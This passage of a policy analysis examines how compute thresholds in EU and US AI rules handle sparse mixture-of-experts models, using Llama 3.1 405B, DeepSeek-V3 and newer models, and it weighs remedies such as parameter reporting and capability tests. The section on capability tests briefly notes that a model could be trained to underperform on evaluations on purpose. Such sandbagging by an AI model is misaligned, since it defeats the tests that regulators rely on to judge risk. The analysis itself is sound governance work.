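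Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, objected to thresholds partly because policies did not specify how to measure compute for modern architectures or quantisation (the use of shorter number formats) (Hooker, 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*). This objection was fair in mid-2024, when there was no standard method. The rules that Erben and colleagues drafted and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines now both give the right result for sparse models, though their instructions still need to be clearer.

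### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 against 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as much compute as the EU threshold, while training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the threshold. Llama's compute implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion, so nearly all of the difference comes from compute per token. Sanderson and colleagues describe Llama's performance as comparable to or worse than DeepSeek-V3's. The threshold therefore separates two models that users might well group together.

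Llama took about 11 times as many operations, based on detailed counts for both models. The table shows how much of that gap sparsity explains under different assumptions about the sparse gain.

| Assumed sparse gain | Share of the gap explained | Factor left for data and other methods | Dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 5.5 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 58% | 2.7 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
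| 7 | 81% | 1.6 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

A dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would have crossed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if the compute gain from sparsity is more than 2.7. The plausible range is 2 to 7, so DeepSeek-V3 is probably below the threshold because it is sparse. The dense model would have crossed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if the gain were more than 27, which is far above any estimate for a model of this kind.

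The other factors are harder to separate. Llama 3.1 405B came out about five months before DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency triples each year, five months accounts for a factor of 1.6, which together with a sparse gain of 7 would explain the whole gap. But a smaller sparse gain combined with much better training data would explain it equally well. Llama may also be unusually inefficient, as the commenter on MIRI's analysis suggested, in which case the gap would be smaller against a better dense model.

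Training compute is a poor measure for comparing the capabilities of models from different generations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon-180B, a dense open model from 2023. This is almost exactly DeepSeek-V3's figure, but newer models had long overtaken Falcon by the time DeepSeek-V3 appeared.

Counting post-training doesn't bring DeepSeek much closer to the EU threshold either. Erben and colleagues note that post-training accounted for about 20% of DeepSeek's compute budget for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. That implies a total of about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold.

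### Newer sparse models

A model's active parameter count is enough to work out how many training tokens would take it to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the table does this with the shortcut formula. The last column assumes 36 trillion training tokens, which is the largest number in the Commission's worked examples and not an estimate of how many each developer used.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP (trillions) | FLOP on 36 trillion tokens |
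|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 | 4 | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 | 16 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 | 32 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 34 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 45 | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 52 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 128 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Three of the four 2026 models would cross the EU threshold with a dataset of that size. Kimi K3 would cross it with much less data. On Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the shortcut gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. If comparisons between tokens added 13%, as they did for DeepSeek-V3, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the choice of formula would determine whether the provider must notify the Commission.

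DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the clearest case of a capable model that is probably below the threshold. Its base version beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's own benchmarks with about a third as many active parameters. The two models are similarly sparse, so most of this improvement must come from something other than sparsity.

Sparse models can also exceed the threshold. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Gupta and colleagues list an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training. If both are right, a sparse model was trained with more than twice the EU's threshold compute before the AI Act became law.

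Sparsity lets a model escape a training-compute threshold only if its training compute is below the threshold but an equivalent dense model's would be above it. If sparsity gives a fourfold compute gain and the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, this applies to models trained with between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that increases its training compute fivefold each year would pass through this range in about ten months.

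A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies also sets compute thresholds. According to *Beyond FLOPs*, a commentary by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and requires notification of others above 10²³. On compute alone, a system like DeepSeek-V3 would fall under the notification requirement, though its dense equivalent might well have fallen under the prohibition.

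### Do developers choose sparsity to stay below a threshold?

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list mixture-of-experts models among the designs that may reach a given level of sophistication with far fewer operations. They warn that FLOP thresholds could steer developers towards such designs for no good policy reason. They also say developers could stop training at the threshold and release models that are more error-prone than necessary. But they give no example of a developer that has done either.

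Erben and colleagues agree that thresholds pressure developers to use compute-efficient methods, but they saw no evidence that combining separately trained models into one mixture of experts would become a common way to avoid thresholds.

The history of sparse models suggests that developers had motives other than avoiding thresholds. Google published sparse language models with hundreds of billions of parameters in 2020 and 2021, and the first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, contained no compute threshold. A developer that can match a dense model with a quarter of the operations has a strong financial reason to do so, whatever the law requires.

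DeepSeek-V3 also doesn't appear to have been designed around the EU threshold, since a developer that wanted the best model below 10²⁵ FLOP could have used up to 2.7 times as much compute. Moonshot AI more than tripled active parameters between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, moving its models towards the threshold.

None of this rules out the motive in a particular case, and a developer would have little reason to disclose it. A cluster of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP would be better evidence. Public estimates are too rough to show one, since even Epoch AI's "Confident" grade allows for an error of up to a factor of 3. Notifications to the Commission won't show one either, because providers of models below the threshold don't have to notify. To find one, the AI Office would have to ask those providers for their figures.

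### The case that the thresholds treat sparse models fairly

A FLOP threshold applies the same rule to every developer because it counts the operations that the chips performed. Idle experts perform none, so leaving them out is not a loophole. A cloud provider can also check how much compute a customer used without knowing anything about the model's architecture, which would not be possible if the rule adjusted for sparsity.

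Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argue that compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute only a very crude proxy for risk. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the study with Erben.

For this reason they want compute thresholds to be only an initial filter. Crossing one should lead to notification, model evaluations and perhaps a few precautions such as better security. Capability tests should then determine what further measures the developer must take. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, without assuming that they are all harmful.

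Some misses are acceptable in a filter of this kind, but a miss is serious if no other check follows. In the EU, a sparse model below the threshold could avoid the model evaluations that would have revealed its capabilities.

Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to evade because a developer cannot use less compute and keep the same capabilities. They limit this claim to a fixed architecture and training algorithm, so it does not cover a developer that switches from dense to sparse models. They classify efficiency gains as ordinary progress rather than circumvention. This seems right for an industry that has largely switched to sparse models, since a developer that already uses them cannot get the same reduction in compute again.

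Erben and colleagues propose using thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not to track a fixed level of capability. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the existing one would capture many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

This approach aims to identify the most advanced models, and compute is a good guide to them as long as the leading developers also use the most compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in Transformer, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of reducing their compute. The threshold will still catch sparse models if the leading developers train them at very large scale.

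The approach works less well for models that match others with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 would be 27 times below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although it performed about as well as a dense model that is only 2.5 times below it. Neither would count as one of the most compute-intensive models, but DeepSeek-V3 would rank far lower than its capabilities suggest.

### The case that they do not

Hooker mainly objects that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She considers fixed thresholds shortsighted and points to small models that outperform larger ones. DeepSeek-V3, released after her essay, and Llama 3.1 405B, released around the same time as it, fit this description well.

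Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that there is no need to lower the threshold whenever smaller models become more capable, because the AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk even below the threshold. This is a good answer only if the Commission finds out about such models. Providers must notify the Commission mainly on the basis of compute, so the reply is weakest for the sparse models that prompted the objection.

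Gupta and colleagues argue that thresholds based on parameters or FLOP don't account for the role of data. In one of their examples, a specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test of identifying objects in images, while a general-purpose model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This tells us little about the AI Act's threshold, which applies to general-purpose models, because a specialised model can beat a general one at its own task without being able to do much else.

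Their evidence on efficiency is more relevant. In less than a year, researchers raised the best accuracy of comparable vision models on the ImageNet test from 81.8% to 84.4%, while cutting the number of operations by 42%. However, these are small image models, and the operation counts appear to be for processing one image, not for training.

They also cite Pixelfly, a method of sparse training. It is easy to take this as evidence about mixture-of-experts models, but the method removes weights and so reduces parameters and operations together. A mixture-of-experts model usually increases the total number of parameters. The example shows that developers can separate performance from compute, but not by how much routing does so. (The caption of the relevant chart gives an average FLOP reduction of 200%, which is impossible, so the size of the saving is unclear too.)

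Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn conclude that FLOP thresholds will always include some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. Heim and Koessler would agree, which is why they want a second stage of testing. The two pairs disagree about what follows from these errors. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want a clear, measurable rule, because a test with many qualitative parts would create uncertainty, but they don't propose a specific replacement for FLOP.

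*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also objects that developers can improve a model outside the main training run. They can let it use more compute when it answers, train it on a larger model's outputs, or fine-tune it, typically for less than 1% of the original compute. Sparsity reduces the operations needed for the first method. DeepSeek-V3 uses about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, so it can reason for many more tokens with the same total. Running costs fall by less, because the chips must hold all the experts in memory, including those a token does not use.

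Erben and colleagues would not count extra compute used to run a model after training toward a training threshold, because this happens downstream of the developer. They would count it when it is part of training, for example when a model generates its own practice problems and learns from its answers.

### Is sparsity different from other efficiency gains?

The gain from sparsity is not especially large compared with other improvements. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. These methods usually use around 1% of the pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the large language models they examined. A threshold that misses a sparse model because of a 2- to 7-fold gain can miss a well-tuned dense model for the same reason.

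General progress also weakens a fixed threshold faster than sparsity does. If efficiency triples each year, a twofold gain equals about 8 months of progress and a sevenfold gain about 21 months. At that rate, a developer could achieve about 11 times as much with 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2026 as in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force.

The switch from dense to sparse models, however, happens only once. After it, regulators can compare sparse models with each other, and a higher compute figure again suggests a more capable model, at least among models of a similar age. The remaining distortion affects comparisons with the few large dense models. Sparse designs are still improving, by about 1.4 times a year on a rough estimate for 2021 to 2025, but this is only one part of the general trend.

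The EU's threshold may have included the efficiency gain from sparsity all along. Heim and Koessler give GPT-4 as an example of a model that a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would cover. If GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, as rumoured, the threshold reflects what a sparse model could do in 2023. On that view, DeepSeek-V3 benefited mainly from later improvements, while the threshold was strict for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed more compute for the same result because it is dense.

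Sparsity is also easier to observe than most efficiency gains. Anyone with a model's configuration file can calculate its total and active parameters, but nobody can read the quality of its training data from a file. A specific correction for sparse models is therefore possible, but it would be unfair, because a developer that cut training compute by a factor of 4 with a router would face a stricter limit than one that did so with better data, even if both models had the same compute and capabilities.

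### The opposite problem: too many models

Some capable models stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, but a growing number of models will exceed it. Erben and colleagues forecast how many will have done so by three dates up to August 2026, and their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. That range is too wide to plan with, but they note aggressive projections put hundreds of models over the threshold by 2026.

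A separate extrapolation of current trends gives a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. Both medians far exceed the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on.

These forecasts make it hard to justify lowering the threshold to include sparse models. If a sparse model needs one-seventh of the training compute of an equivalent dense model, the threshold would have to fall to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cover the sparse equivalent of any dense model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. By the estimates that Gupta and colleagues list, the lower threshold would also cover Falcon-180B, Claude 2 and Llama 3 70B, all from 2023 or early 2024. A cut-off by release date could exclude these older models, but Erben and colleagues point out that such extra conditions would make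 the rules considerably more complicated.

Cheaper computing has a similar effect. Hyperdimensional argues that thresholds must rise as compute becomes cheaper to avoid burdening small companies, but that higher thresholds will miss more of the capable models that efficient training makes possible. Heim and Koessler likewise say that better efficiency is a reason both to lower a threshold, because each operation achieves more, and to raise it, because more developers can afford to reach it.

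### Thresholds in effective compute

Thresholds based on effective compute would in principle remove the advantage of sparse models, but the conversion from actual compute is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the EU threshold with an assumed efficiency gain of 2 but above it with a gain of 4, and both figures are reasonable.

Heim and Koessler currently advise regulators not to use effective compute. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use or when to take it, and a developer can only measure performance after training. An outside check may also require access to proprietary information. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is better suited to companies' internal decisions, and could become more widely useful with a standard set of benchmarks.

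Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could fund their own ablation studies, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to see how much it contributes. For a sparse model, this would mean training a dense model of the same quality on the same data, which the developer would have to share. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million, under assumptions they describe as optimistic. At that price, a dense counterpart to DeepSeek-V3 would cost roughly $5 million to $18 million in chip time.

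A series of smaller models would be cheaper, but current fitted laws give gains from 1.4 to 11 when extrapolated to DeepSeek-V3's scale. A regulator would need experiments much closer to that scale to set a defensible figure.

### Scheduled and relative thresholds

Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, and lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. A review could handle sparse models by checking how much compute the most capable recent models used, without estimating the gain from any one method. It would need reliable figures for models both below and above the threshold, or it would cover only the models that the existing rule already catches.

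Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, proposes dynamic thresholds as one remedy. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in how regulators set these limits. One version, which Erben and colleagues also consider, would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. The extrapolation to 2028 suggests that this would keep the number of covered models roughly stable, with a median of 14 to 16 and an interval of 6 to 35.

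A relative threshold fits the aim of covering the most advanced 10 to 20 models, but it can still miss efficient sparse models. The largest estimate on Gupta and colleagues' 2024 list is 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a quarter below a threshold set at a tenth of that, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may not disclose or may disclose only when it suits them.

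### Reporting total and active parameters

The easiest improvement is for providers to report total parameters, active parameters and the number of training tokens together. The last two are enough to estimate compute to within about 15% for a model like DeepSeek-V3, and the ratio of total to active parameters shows whether a comparison with dense models is misleading.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) notes that a sparse model needs more training tokens than a dense model of the same total size to use the same compute. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas a dense model with as many total parameters would have used the same compute after about 0.8 trillion. Training-set size, which the AI Act already lists among its designation criteria, can therefore flag a sparse model that its compute figure would not.

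Reporting would need a rule on which weights count as active, because developers disagree about whether to count the input embedding. The reporting requirement also might not apply to open sparse models just below the threshold, because providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Many developers of these models publish the sizes anyway.

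A limit on total parameters would be a poor substitute for reporting them. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that changing the number of experts barely affects compute. If DeepSeek had used 128 routed experts per layer instead of 256, V3's total would have fallen from 671 billion parameters to about 344 billion, with almost the same training compute. Heim and Koessler give a similar reason for ranking parameter counts below compute as a guide to risk. They note that a mixture-of-experts design can greatly change the number of parameters without necessarily making the model more capable.

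Setting the threshold by training cost instead of compute would change little for sparse models. DeepSeek priced the chip time for DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, which is 80% of the roughly $7 million that Erben and colleagues equate with 10²⁵ FLOP. This suggests that V3 would be much closer to a cost limit than to a compute limit, but the $7 million figure implies that chips run at about 70% of their 16-bit peak, far above the 39% that DeepSeek achieved. With a more realistic price for 10²⁵ FLOP, V3 would be about as far below one limit as the other.

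### Capability tests

Capability tests measure what a compute threshold is meant to predict, and they do not depend on a model's architecture. But a developer can run them only after training, small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Failing a test also does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

Sparse models also make it harder to choose which tests a threshold should use. In Tian and colleagues' matched pair, the dense model did much better on a reasoning test and the sparse one on a coding test. A threshold based on either test alone could cover one model but not the other. Erben and colleagues recommend a varied set of benchmarks, which would reduce this effect. Regulators would also need to check that the set does not favour one type of model.

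Testing every model would be expensive, so compute is still useful for deciding which models to test. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with testing, and argue that requirements that are cheap and easy to reverse can rely on cruder measures than costly requirements can. For sparse models, this could mean a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, above which a provider would only have to report its parameter and token counts and its scores on a standard set of tests. This threshold would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and its older dense contemporaries, at little cost to their developers. The full duties would still apply only above the higher threshold or after the Commission designated a model based on its test results.
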